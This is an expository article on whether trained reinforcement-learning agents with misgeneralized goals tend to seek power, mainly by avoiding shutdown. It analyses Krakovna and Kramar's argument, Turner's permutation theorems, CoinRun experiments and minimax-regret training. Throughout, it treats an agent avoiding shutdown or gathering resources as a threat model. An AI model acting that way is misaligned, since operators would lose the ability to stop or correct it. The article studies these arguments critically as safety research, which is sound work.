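# Predicting power-seeking in trained agents from goal misgeneralization

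## Trained agents, misgeneralized goals and the gap in the first theorems

In AI safety research, power-seeking is an agent's tendency to put itself in positions from which it could achieve many different goals, for instance by gathering resources or avoiding shutdown. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued informally that capable agents would behave this way almost regardless of their final goals. Starting in 2019, Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, and his collaborators turned part of that argument into theorems. The theorems describe agents that act optimally for a reward function drawn from a very wide set.

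Engineers instead train agents by reinforcement learning. They let a neural network act, reward some of what it does, and adjust it so that rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. The network then has to act in situations that training never covered. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), both then at DeepMind, tried to extend the theorems to such agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. Their short proof is discussed below.

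### States, rewards and the best policy

The mathematics uses a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. Each state has a reward, a number that the agent collects whenever it is in that state. A reward vector lists these rewards, one per state, and in Krakovna and Kramar's model such a vector also represents a possible goal. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, and a reward two steps away by γ². An optimal policy maximizes the expected discounted total reward.

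An agent starts in a state with reward 0 and can go left or right. Going left takes it to state L, where it stays and collects 1 per step. Going right takes it through a corridor state with reward 0 to state R, where it stays and collects 2 per step. With discount factor γ, the discounted return is γ/(1−γ) for going left and 2γ²/(1−γ) for going right. When γ = 0.9, these returns are 9 and 16.2, so the optimal policy goes right. When γ = 0.4, they are about 0.67 and 0.53, so the optimal policy goes left, because the extra step of discounting outweighs the higher reward.

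If we keep γ at 0.9 and swap the rewards of L and R, going left is worth 18 and going right is worth 8.1, so the best action flips even though the layout hasn't changed. The power-seeking proofs rely mainly on swaps like this one.

### What "most reward functions" covers

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; NeurIPS 2021) proved that when one action leaves an agent with a copy of the options another action offers, plus some more, the first action tends to be optimal. "Tends" means that if we take any reward vector and permute its entries among the states in every possible way, the action with more options is optimal for at least as many permutations as the other. It follows that, for an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward and for any given state, including one that represents shutdown, most permutations make it optimal to avoid getting stuck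 there. Suppose the agent could settle in one of three states, one of them shutdown, and the rewards 1, 2 and 3 are assigned to them in some order. The agent settles in the state with reward 3, which is the shutdown state in only two of the six orders. This count weights every order equally, but Turner and colleagues note that some orders may be likelier in practice, since designers usually try to write a good reward function.

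They also restrict the result to optimal policies in finite MDPs, though they expect, without proof, that the main conclusions extend further. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the optimality requirement. It requires only that permuting the rewards can move the agent's choice from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. Krakovna and Kramar build on this later version.

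Even so, they give two reasons why the theorems do not settle what a trained agent will do. The agent may not learn to optimize the reward it received in training. Training also shapes whatever goal the agent learns to reflect what its designers prefer, so that goal is not a random pick from all possible rewards.

The second reason is more serious. We can infer little about a small, carefully filtered subset from what is true of most of an enormous set. Most strings of letters are gibberish, for example, but typists mostly produce words. Perhaps training filters goals in the same way and removes exactly those that favour avoiding shutdown. Answering this objection requires explaining which goals survive training and why they might still be bad. Research on goal misgeneralization supplies the second part of that answer.

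### Correct feedback, wrong goal

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave the definition that Krakovna, one of its co-authors, later relied on. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, a model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. Provisionally, a model has the capabilities for a task if a little extra tuning would make it do the task well. Its behaviour fits a goal if an observer can describe that behaviour as solving the task. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally, so it is weaker than Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that the agent learns such a representation.

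A running example in the same paper comes from a simulated 3D world, where an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know. During training, a scripted bot that visits them in the correct order often accompanies the agent, which learns to follow it. When the experimenters substitute a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent follows that one too, still avoiding obstacles skilfully as its score falls further below zero. The agent's observations include its past reward, so it could have detected the problem.

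By contrast, when the experimenters leave the partner alone and turn the agent's view upside down, the agent gets stuck near the top of the map and does nothing coherent. This is a loss of competence, and it is usually the less harmful failure, because an agent that stands still or moves at random would normally score about 0 or 1 in this world. The two failures also respond differently to remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates this with an agent that plans using one learned model of how the world works and another of which outcomes are good. Improving the first model makes the agent more competent, but if the second is biased, the agent uses the extra competence to pursue the wrong outcomes.

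Goal misgeneralization also differs from a badly specified reward. Suppose a game's designers want the player to collect a coin but reward distance travelled. An agent that runs past the coin still earns the reward they specified, so the fault is in the reward. In goal misgeneralization, the reward was right for every situation in training, but the feedback was consistent with several goals, and the agent's behaviour came to fit one that nobody intended. The agent then scores poorly on that same reward once the situation changes. Both faults can occur in one system.

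### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) contains the demonstration that nearly everyone cites, including Krakovna and Kramar. It uses CoinRun, a simple platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and receives 10 points for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The team trained the agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. After training, they placed the coin at random reachable locations.

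The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the agent could not have distinguished the two goals from its feedback.

Langosco and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly improved the results, and larger fractions helped more. Because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by chance, they also compared their agents with a policy that ignores it. Even the agent that had never met a displaced coin in training missed it somewhat less often than such a policy would. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different algorithm, ten random seeds and 1,000 test episodes, and their agent scored almost the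 same whether or not the coin was visible. When they spread the coins over the last fifth of each training level, the resulting agent went for coins anywhere.

It is less clear which wrong goal the agent had. The network has one output that picks actions and another that estimates future reward. The estimate was highest at the end wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on it. So the team let the agent pass through the wall. In all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right, away from where the estimate was highest. The estimates fit the goal of reaching the wall but the actions fit the goal of moving right, which is hard to reconcile with any model that assigns a trained agent one reward vector.

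The same paper offers a way to test whether behaviour like this is goal-directed. It compares how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing one of a list of rewards with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule that turns observations into moves. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths towards the goal's old location were goal-directed, and 0.07 for paths built to imitate a policy that had memorized a single route. The paper acknowledges that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so whether the CoinRun agent is goal-directed has to be judged by watching what it does.

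These experiments were done in 2021 and 2022 on small networks. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to fail, so they say the examples reveal little about how common the failure is. Later work has tried to prevent the failure or predict it.

On prevention, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent that kept learning in the test levels, without any information about reward there, went for the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two training objectives. Ordinary training maximizes average reward over levels, so an agent with the wrong goal can come close to the optimum if it fails only on rare levels. The alternative is to minimize worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable score. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximizes average reward, but impossible when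 it approximately minimizes worst-case regret. In its grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more resistant to goal misgeneralization, although they did not always find the policy that the theory calls for.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek one coloured shape in a maze, or one and then another in a second stage of training. They then gave each agent all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. A single score per object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the pairs held back for testing. Shape usually mattered more than colour (the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues saw in one of their mazes), and preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. The agents' behaviour in new situations was therefore orderly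 and depended on the whole course of training. Krakovna and Kramar's model doesn't account for this dependence because it treats the learned goal as a random draw from the goals that fit the training.

### Shutdown as the test case

Goal misgeneralization explains how a wrong goal can survive correct feedback, but not which wrong goal will. Shah and colleagues state that their account shows only that the intended and the unintended outcome are both possible. Krakovna and Kramar try to predict the agent's behaviour without resolving that uncertainty. If most of the goals that fit the training behaviour lead to the same action in a new situation, one can predict the action without knowing the goal.

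The power-seeking action they chose to analyse is avoiding shutdown. In the theory of Turner and colleagues, an agent's power in a state is, roughly, how well it could do from there on average over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave then has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle either there or in one neighbouring state has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. Staying in operation is therefore a way of seeking power. It is also about the simplest to analyse, since the proof has to compare only one action and its dead end with everything else the agent might do. Avoiding shutdown matters in practice because operators would first try to stop a misbehaving system by switching it off. Acquiring resources or taking control away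 from people would be a much stronger form of power-seeking, and the shutdown result does not by itself show that an agent would do either.

The 2023 claim assumes that training leaves an agent with one goal, picked at random from all the goals that fit its behaviour in training. The agent then faces a new situation, from which it cannot return to any state it visited in training, and must choose between shutting down and carrying on. If it gives enough weight to later rewards, most of the goals it might have learned would lead it to carry on. The guaranteed size of that majority grows with the number of states the agent could keep returning to.

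## The goals that fit what the agent did in training

Picking a goal at random from those that fit an agent's training requires an exact test of fit. Krakovna and Kramar divide the environment's states into two sets. S_train contains the states the agent visited during training, and S_ood (for "out of distribution") contains the rest. A reward vector belongs to the training-compatible goal set, G_T, if the action the trained agent would choose in each state in S_train has the highest expected reward under that vector. Expected reward here means, as in their proof, the expected discounted total from that state on.

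### A world with three states

Suppose an agent starts in state s and can go left to L or right to R. It then stays there. In training it always goes left, so S_train contains s and L, and S_ood contains only R. We can write a goal as three numbers, the rewards of s, L and R in that order.

With a discount factor of 0.9, settling in a state with reward x is worth 9x. The reward of s, whatever its value, adds the same amount to both options. Going left is therefore optimal exactly when L's reward is at least as high as R's. The goal (0, 3, 2) fits, since left is worth 27 and right 18, but (0, 1, 5) does not, since left is worth 9 and right 45.

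The definition tests the agent's actions only in visited states, but it still constrains the reward of R, an unvisited state. The agent could have gone to R and did not, which rules out any goal that gives R a higher reward than L.

If we draw the rewards of L and R independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, half of the draws fit the agent's choice. With ten such choices, each between its own pair of states, one draw in 1,024 would fit them all. By that measure, training narrows the set of fitting rewards quickly, but the set is still infinite, and no single state's reward has a fixed value.

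### Same rewards or same actions

Krakovna and Kramar describe the set in several ways that do not quite match. In their abstract, they call it the set of goals consistent with the training rewards. In their introduction, they say a goal is "consistent" if the agent's behaviour on the training data is optimal for it. They define goals as internal representations of outcomes that the agent favours or disfavours.

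To see the difference between the descriptions, suppose that the designers trained the three-state agent with the reward vector (0, 1, 0).

| Goal (s, L, R) | Same rewards as training in s and L | Left is optimal | Left is the only optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | yes | yes | yes |
| (0, 3, 2) | no | yes | yes |
| (0, 1, 5) | yes | no | no |
| (0, 1, 1) | yes | yes, tied | no |
| (0, 0, 0) | no | yes, tied | no |
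| (0, 0, 1) | no | no | no |

The goal (0, 1, 5) assigns exactly the rewards that the agent received, but an agent pursuing it would have gone right. The goal (0, 3, 2) assigns different rewards but still makes left the best choice. So neither the set of goals that fit the rewards nor the set that fit the actions contains the other. The formal definition of G_T is based on actions, but one step of the proof relies on rewards. That step permutes the rewards of unvisited states, which leaves the rewards received in training unchanged. This does not by itself show that the same actions stay optimal.

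The two readings differ more when the agent explores. Most reinforcement learners try both directions before they settle on one. If this agent had entered R a few times, it would have visited all three states, and only (0, 1, 0) would match all the training rewards. Going left would still be optimal for every goal that rewards L at least as much as R. The rewards an agent receives in training can thus determine the reward function completely while its final behaviour remains compatible with half of all goals.

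The training reward itself can also fail the test of optimal actions, as it does if the designers' reward was (0, 1, 5) and the agent never discovered R. Krakovna and Kramar rule out this case by assuming that training yields an optimal policy on the training data.

The remaining description concerns the agent's internal representations, not just its behaviour. The behaviour of a ball that always rolls left because the floor slopes fits (0, 1, 0) as well as the agent's does, but nobody thinks the ball represents a goal. Any system with regular behaviour has a set of compatible reward vectors, so the existence of the set is no evidence that the system has learned one of them. Krakovna and Kramar make the separate assumption that the agent has. They mention that Rohin Shah, a colleague at DeepMind, calls the members of the set "training-behavioral" objectives, a useful name because they qualify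 by matching the agent's behaviour in training.

### Why behaviour leaves the reward open

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer a reward function from observed behaviour, encountered the same set much earlier. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and identified the size of that set as a key difficulty. They wanted to recover one meaningful reward from an expert's behaviour, so they looked for a rule to choose among the candidates, whereas Krakovna and Kramar keep all of them.

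The set G_T is large because optimality imposes only inequalities. For a fixed policy, the discounted total reward is a weighted sum of the state rewards. Requiring the agent's policy to do at least as well as a given alternative therefore gives a linear inequality in those rewards, and G_T consists of the reward vectors that satisfy all such inequalities. Any positive multiple of a goal that fits also fits, and so does the sum of any two goals that fit. In CoinRun, rewarding the coin and rewarding the end of the level both fit, so every mixture of the two does as well. Krakovna and Kramar's example includes only the two unmixed goals.

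A formula that Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take over from earlier work generates every compatible reward for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Their rewards may depend on the action and the step as well as the state. The formula is

reward of an action = V(this state) − expected V(next state) − A,

where V can be any number for each state and step. The penalty A is zero for the actions that the expert takes and any number from zero upwards for the actions that the expert avoids. In a two-step version of the three-state world, let V be 1 for s, 0.5 for L and 0.2 for R, and let the penalty for going right be 0.3. Moving left then earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and moving right earns 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5. Adding the rewards of staying in L or R for the last step, left totals 1 and right totals 0.7, so right falls short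 by exactly the penalty. Apart from a limit on the size of rewards, we could have chosen V and the penalty freely, and left would have come out optimal every time.

Changing V while keeping the penalties fixed is a case of potential shaping, in which extra rewards for moving between states cancel out along any path. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends a 1999 proof that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal by characterizing all the transformations with that property. Most of these lie outside Krakovna and Kramar's model, whose rewards depend on the state alone. In another respect, their set is more permissive than that of Metelli and colleagues, because it requires the expert's action to be optimal only in visited states rather than in every state.

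Some goals in the set are useless as explanations. If V and all the penalties are zero, every reward is zero and every policy is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that this reward is always a solution to the inverse problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) gives a constant positive reward as another example. An agent with the all-zero goal has no reason to go left or to accept or avoid shutdown, so we couldn't use its goal to predict what it will do next.

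Whether such goals belong to G_T depends on whether an action that ties for the best counts as having "the highest" expected reward. In the three-state world, exact ties have probability zero if we draw the rewards from a continuous range, so the question hardly matters there. But goals with near-ties, such as (0, 0.501, 0.5), belong to G_T under either reading, although an agent with that goal would lose very little by going right.

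### Goals that agree in training and part outside it

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the possibility that two goals agree throughout training. Their paper, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, is mainly about getting an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, but one of its lemmas applies to training in general. They call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution of situations available for training. This test is stricter than Krakovna and Kramar's and corresponds to the last column of the table. The all-zero goal fails it because going right is optimal for that goal but not for (0, 1, 0).

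Friedl and colleagues say that the other objective diverges substantially from the intended one if, in some distribution, every policy that is optimal for the other objective does very badly by the intended one. If the other objective also diverges in this way, and the training method may return any agent that is optimal in training, then by the lemma the method may return an agent that misgeneralizes.

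The proof constructs an agent that acts optimally for the other objective everywhere. Its behaviour in training is also optimal for the intended objective, because the two objectives have the same optimal policies there, so the training method may return this agent. It does very badly on the intended objective in the distribution where the two objectives diverge.

Their example is a system that learns to label code as correct or faulty from a human engineer's judgements. If all the engineer's labels in training are right, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" earn the same reward. The two goals lead to different answers on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

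The lemma establishes only that the bad outcome "may" occur, without giving its probability. It would not apply to a training method that reliably selected the intended goal from those that fit. Krakovna and Kramar's random draw supplies the probabilities.

### What shrinks the set

The most direct way to rule out a goal is to train the agent in a situation where that goal would lead to a different action from the other candidates. The goals (0, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 2) both send the agent left from s. Suppose we add a task in which the agent can either go to R or take a gamble with an even chance of reaching L or an empty state with reward 0. Under the first goal, the gamble is better, with an average of 0.5 per step against 0 for R. Under the second, R is better, with 2 per step against an average of 1.5 for the gamble. The agent's choice therefore rules out one of the two goals. *Invariance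 in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* cites earlier work in which combining behaviour from several tasks reduced the ambiguity.

Restrictions on what counts as a goal also shrink the set. Krakovna and Kramar allow only nonnegative rewards in their shutdown argument, which excludes a goal such as (0, 0, −1), where the agent cares only about staying out of R. Some work on inverse reinforcement learning requires every action the expert avoids to be worse by at least a fixed margin, which removes the all-zero goal and the near-ties. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* proposes a penalty on rewards that make unobserved actions look optimal. In that field, however, an analyst chooses the restriction to get a sensible answer. A restriction is informative about a trained agent only if the learning process favours the same goals.

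If we restrict goals to state rewards, a modeller who gets the environment slightly wrong may get the compatible goals badly wrong. Metelli and colleagues show that without this restriction, a small change in the environment's transition probabilities moves the set of compatible rewards only slightly. In their counterexample with the restriction, the expert's action leads to the first of two states with probability just above one half. If we lower that probability to just below one half, the goals that justify the action switch from favouring the first state to favouring the second. Some rewards in the old set are then at least 1 away from everything in the new set, on a scale from −1 to 1, however small the change in probability was.

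Which goals fit also depends on the discount factor, γ. If a corridor state with reward 0 lies between s and R, left is optimal when L's reward is at least γ times R's. A goal that gives 1 for L and 1.05 for R fits when γ is 0.9, because 0.9 × 1.05 is about 0.95. It no longer fits when γ is 0.99, because the product is then about 1.04. Krakovna and Kramar's result concerns discount factors near 1, and the set of goals that fit can change as γ rises towards 1.

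An observer who has only a fixed record of behaviour is also uncertain about which goals are in the set. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) addresses this with two estimates of the set, one that lies inside the true set and one that contains it.

### How often training must tell the goals apart

The exact definition excludes a goal if, in even one situation it visits, the agent acts in a way the goal does not recommend. Real training is approximate, so such a goal can survive if the mismatch occurs only in rare situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* works out how rare those situations have to be.

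The paper considers an intended goal and a proxy, a different goal that calls for similar behaviour in most of training. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy scores more than a chosen amount C below the best possible score on the intended goal. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. Scores run from 0 to 1, and training produces some policy whose average score is within ε of the best possible.

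If α is no larger than ε, that policy can be one that pursues the proxy everywhere. Such a policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. For example, suppose 1% of training levels and 95% of deployment levels are distinguishing, C is 0.5, and training gets within 0.02 of the best average. The policy's average loss in training is then at most 0.01, which is within the tolerance, but at deployment it can be more than 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475.

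Training to minimize worst-case regret closes this gap in theory, because an imagined adversary can choose the levels where the agent falls furthest short. A policy that can observe which level it is in could act optimally in all of them, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore falls at most ε short of optimal on any mix of levels, including the mix at deployment. The paper also proves the converse, that a policy within ε of the best on every mix is within ε of the minimum worst-case regret.

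The team built three maze games in which a mouse moves around a grid. In one, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, so the proxy is to reach the corner. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish, so the proxy is to reach the dish. In the third and most complex game, the mouse uses keys to open chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that overvalues keys wastes time collecting them. The team varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

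Ordinary training drew levels at random from the mix. In the corner and key games, the agents misgeneralized until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of it. In the dish game, about 1% was enough to prevent this. Agents trained below these thresholds were still competent, since they did well on non-distinguishing levels and scored highly by the proxy on distinguishing ones. Given how much the thresholds vary, the 2% that sufficed in CoinRun seems specific to that game and a poor guide to others.

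The regret-based methods store the levels on which the agent seems to fall furthest short of the best achievable score, and train it on those. One of these methods, ACCEL, also makes random edits to the stored levels. For the best achievable score, the team tried both the highest score the agent had reached on each level and the exact answer from a program that solves the maze.

In the corner game, every regret-based version generalized correctly at a share of 1%, a tenth of what ordinary training needed. With the solver, ACCEL generalized correctly in all three games at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. But few realistic tasks have such a solver, and with the other estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the key game. When chests are scarce, the agent rarely reaches a high score by luck, so the highest score so far understates what was possible. The estimated regret can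 then lead the method to neglect the levels that would correct the agent.

The guarantee also weakens when the agent cannot see which level it is in, since there may then be no single policy that is optimal in all of them. The approach assumes that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. Friedl and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, if an evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal in training will reproduce the evaluator's judgements, including the wrong ones. The additional situations then shrink the set of goals that fit by removing the intended goal.

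Krakovna and Kramar's argument concerns situations that never occur in training, which corresponds to a zero share of distinguishing levels. At that share, even an exactly optimal policy can pursue the proxy, and a method that only replays training levels has no distinguishing levels to replay. ACCEL could still prevent misgeneralization, but only when the team let it edit ordinary levels into distinguishing ones.

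## Counting goals by permuting their rewards

The training-compatible goal set is infinite, so nobody can count how many of its members favour a given action. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) instead sort goals into finite families whose members differ only in which state gets which reward, then compare how many goals within each family favour each action. Krakovna and Kramar adopt these definitions almost unchanged.

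### Orbits and decision rules

The orbit of a reward vector contains every vector we can make by permuting its entries, as long as the result belongs to the set of goals under study. Suppose an agent chooses one of four states, W, X, Y or Z, and stays there. The vector (0, 0, 0, 1) rewards only Z. There are 24 ways to permute four entries, but swapping zeros changes nothing, so the orbit has only four members: (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1).

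Restricting the set of goals can make an orbit smaller. In the three-state world discussed earlier, a goal fits the agent's training only if L's reward is at least as high as R's. There are six ways to assign the rewards 0, 1 and 2 to s, L and R, but only (0, 2, 1), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0) fit, so the orbit has three members within the training-compatible set.

A decision rule f takes a reward vector θ and gives the probabilities of the agent's actions, with f(A | θ) the probability that the agent takes an action from the set A. In the four-state example, let A₀ contain only the action that leads to W, and let A₁ contain the other three actions. A vector favours A₁ if f(A₁ | θ) is greater than f(A₀ | θ), and A₀ if it is smaller. (Krakovna and Kramar's Definition 2 has a misprint that puts the same action set on both sides of this inequality.) The rule prefers A₁ by an n-fold majority if,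 in every orbit, at least n times as many vectors favour A₁ as favour A₀.

An agent that goes to the state with the highest reward chooses A₀ for (1, 0, 0, 0) and A₁ for the other three vectors in the orbit, a majority of three to one.

### Why n permutations give an n-fold majority

A decision rule is multiply retargetable from A₀ to A₁ if, for each orbit, we can find n permutations that meet three conditions:

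1. Each permutation turns every vector that favours A₀ into one that favours A₁.
2. The permuted vector still belongs to the set of goals under study.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same vector, even when they start from different vectors.

In the example, the three permutations swap W's reward with that of X, Y or Z. They turn (1, 0, 0, 0) into the three other members of its orbit.

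The theorem states that a rule with n such permutations prefers A₁ by an n-fold majority. To prove it, suppose that k vectors in some orbit favour A₀. Applying one of the permutations gives k vectors that favour A₁. These are all different because we can undo the permutation. A second permutation gives k more, and by condition 3 none of them repeats a vector we already have. After n permutations, we have n × k different vectors that favour A₁. They belong to the same orbit, since they have the same entries and condition 2 keeps them in the set. Other vectors in the orbit may also favour A₁, so the ratio is at least n to 1.

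The same swaps work when all four rewards differ. The entries 0, 1, 2 and 3 have 24 arrangements, six of which put the 3 at W. Each swap turns those six into six new arrangements, and together the swaps produce all 18 arrangements that favour A₁.

Condition 3 is easy to overlook, but the other two conditions don't guarantee the twofold majority without it. An appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* gives a counterexample with three outcomes and n = 2. The rule picks the first outcome for the vectors (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1), and one of the other outcomes for the other three arrangements. Swapping the first entry of any of these three vectors with its second or third entry changes the choice. But the six swaps produce only three different vectors, each twice, so the orbit splits three to three.

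Having more options in A₁ is also not enough. Suppose one action leads to outcome 1 for certain, while two others lead to gambles between outcomes 2 and 3. One gamble gives outcome 2 with a 70% chance and outcome 3 with a 30% chance, and the other reverses those chances. Let the rewards be 10, 9 and 0 in some order. If outcome 1 is worth 9, the better gamble is worth only 7 on average, so the agent takes the certain outcome. It does the same if outcome 1 is worth 10, so it takes the certain outcome in four of the six arrangements. The usual way to establish retargetability is to show that the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, where a copy is what we get by relabelling outcomes. That can't be shown here, because relabelling outcomes never turns a certain outcome into a gamble.

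If the larger set of options contains n copies of the smaller one, then in each orbit at least n times as many goals favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Turner and colleagues had earlier proved only that at least half of each orbit favours the larger set, and had conjectured that 500 times as many options would give a ratio of 500 to 1. Turner and Tadepalli prove the conjecture, which raises the guarantee from one half to three quarters of each orbit in an example with four places to settle. Because n is a whole number, three options against two still guarantee only a ratio of 1 to 1, though they conjecture that the true ratio is 3 to 2.

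### Rules that do not maximize

The proof does not assume that the agent picks the best option. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* illustrates this with Pac-Man, who can die at once to a ghost or survive to eat a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. An agent that maximizes reward and one that minimizes it each avoid the ghost in four of the six arrangements. An agent that chooses at random, but with a strong bias towards higher rewards, is more likely than not to avoid the ghost in the same four arrangements as the maximizer.

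More generally, the paper proves the n-fold majority for any rule that depends only on the options' expected rewards, if the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one and the relabellings leave the full list of options unchanged. If we relabel the options and their rewards together, such a rule's choices are relabelled in the same way.

Even a rule that ignores the rewards can meet the theorem's conditions. An agent that picks one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random survives two times in three. No reward vector makes it more likely to die than survive, so there is nothing to retarget and the conditions hold trivially. An agent that always chooses death doesn't meet them, because permuting the rewards can't change what it does. The theorem can therefore cover agents that have no goal, and meeting its conditions is no evidence that an agent has one.

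### What the count leaves out

The definition of an n-fold majority ignores ties. The Pac-Man example includes an agent that picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3. If the ghost is worth 0, the agent always avoids it. If the ghost is worth 5 or 10, the agent chooses it half the time. So two of the six arrangements favour survival and the other four are ties. According to the paper's caption, two thirds of the arrangements strictly favour survival under every rule shown, but for this rule the paper's figures give one third.

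Ties also affect agents that maximize reward. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that, with n permutations, a fraction n/(n+1) of the compatible goals lead to A₁. The rewards 0, 0, 1 and 1 can be assigned to the four-state agent's states in six ways. In three of them, W is worth 0 and the agent chooses A₁. In the other three, W is tied with one other state, so an agent that chooses at random between equally good states is equally likely to choose A₀ or A₁. With n = 3 the formula gives three quarters, but only half of this orbit strictly favours A₁. The theorem implies only that, for at least n/(n+1) of each orbit, the agent is at least as likely to choose from A₁ as from A₀.

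How the agent breaks ties can matter too. If all rewards are zero, permuting them changes nothing, so an agent that goes to W by default will still go there. One such goal in the set is enough to violate condition 1.

The theorem gives only proportions of goals within an orbit, so we need a distribution over goals to turn them into probabilities. If every vector in an orbit is equally likely, as when we draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution, a threefold majority means that, leaving ties aside, the agent favours A₁ with probability at least 3/4. But suppose (1, 0, 0, 0) has probability 0.7 and the other three vectors in its orbit have 0.1 each. Three of the four goals still favour A₁, but the agent will probably go to W. In general, if each goal that favours A₀ is w times as likely as each goal that favours A₁, the guaranteed odds of favouring A₁ fall from n : 1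 to n : w.

Krakovna and Kramar model training as a uniform draw from the set of compatible goals, which critics dispute. The draw also requires a limit on the size of rewards. Multiplying a compatible goal's rewards by any positive number gives another compatible goal, so without a limit the set has no uniform probability distribution. Requiring every reward to lie between 0 and 1 solves the problem, and permuting the rewards keeps them in that range.

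These majorities also need not be transitive. Suppose that, for each of the three arrangements of (1, 0, 0), an agent chooses among actions a, b and c with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 in some order. From most to least likely, the order is a, b, c for the first arrangement; b, c, a for the second; and c, a, b for the third. Then a is likelier than b in two arrangements out of three, b is likelier than c in two, and c is likelier than a in two. So even if most goals make an agent likelier to stay in operation than to shut down, and most make it likelier to gather resources than merely to stay in operation, we would still have to prove separately that most make it likelier to gather resources than to shut down.

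### Retargeting the training process

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to trained agents differently from Krakovna and Kramar. In their version, θ is the reward function that designers supply, and f(A | θ) is the probability that training on it produces a policy that ends up in A. The decision rule is now the whole training process, including its random elements. Retargetability is a property of this process, which produces the policy that may seek power.

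Their simplest example is an agent that learns which of five actions gives the highest reward. It usually takes the action that looks best so far, but with probability ε it explores. If one action has a higher reward than the others, the chance that the agent never tries it in 100 attempts is at most (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6% when ε is 0.2. Once the agent has tried that action, it learns to choose it. We can therefore redirect training by swapping the best action's reward with that of any of the other four. In each orbit, at least four times as many reward vectors train the agent to choose something else as train it to choose any given action.

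The five actions come from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The agent's behavior depends on what we attach the permuted rewards to. Suppose the agent will die unless it begins by climbing down a ladder. Most permutations of rewards over first actions make it do something else and die, while most permutations over the situations it can reach later make it climb down. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, and less useful in practice, than retargetability over final outcomes.

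The next question is whether the agent will leave the first room. Suppose its reward depends on what the screen shows after 1,000 steps. A program that searched every possible future for the best final screen would leave under most reward functions, because far more screens are possible outside the room than inside it. The ratio of reward functions under which it leaves to those under which it stays is at least the number of final screens that require leaving divided by the number that do not, rounded down.

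These reward functions can assign any number to any screen, so most of them would look like random noise to a person. A designer would be more likely to reward the items the agent holds at the end, with one weight for each type of item, so the vector would have four entries. The agent can get a key in the first room, but has to leave for a sword, a torch or an amulet. If the weights are positive, this simpler description of the goals reduces the guaranteed majority for leaving from a huge ratio to 3 to 1, even though the game and the choice are the same.

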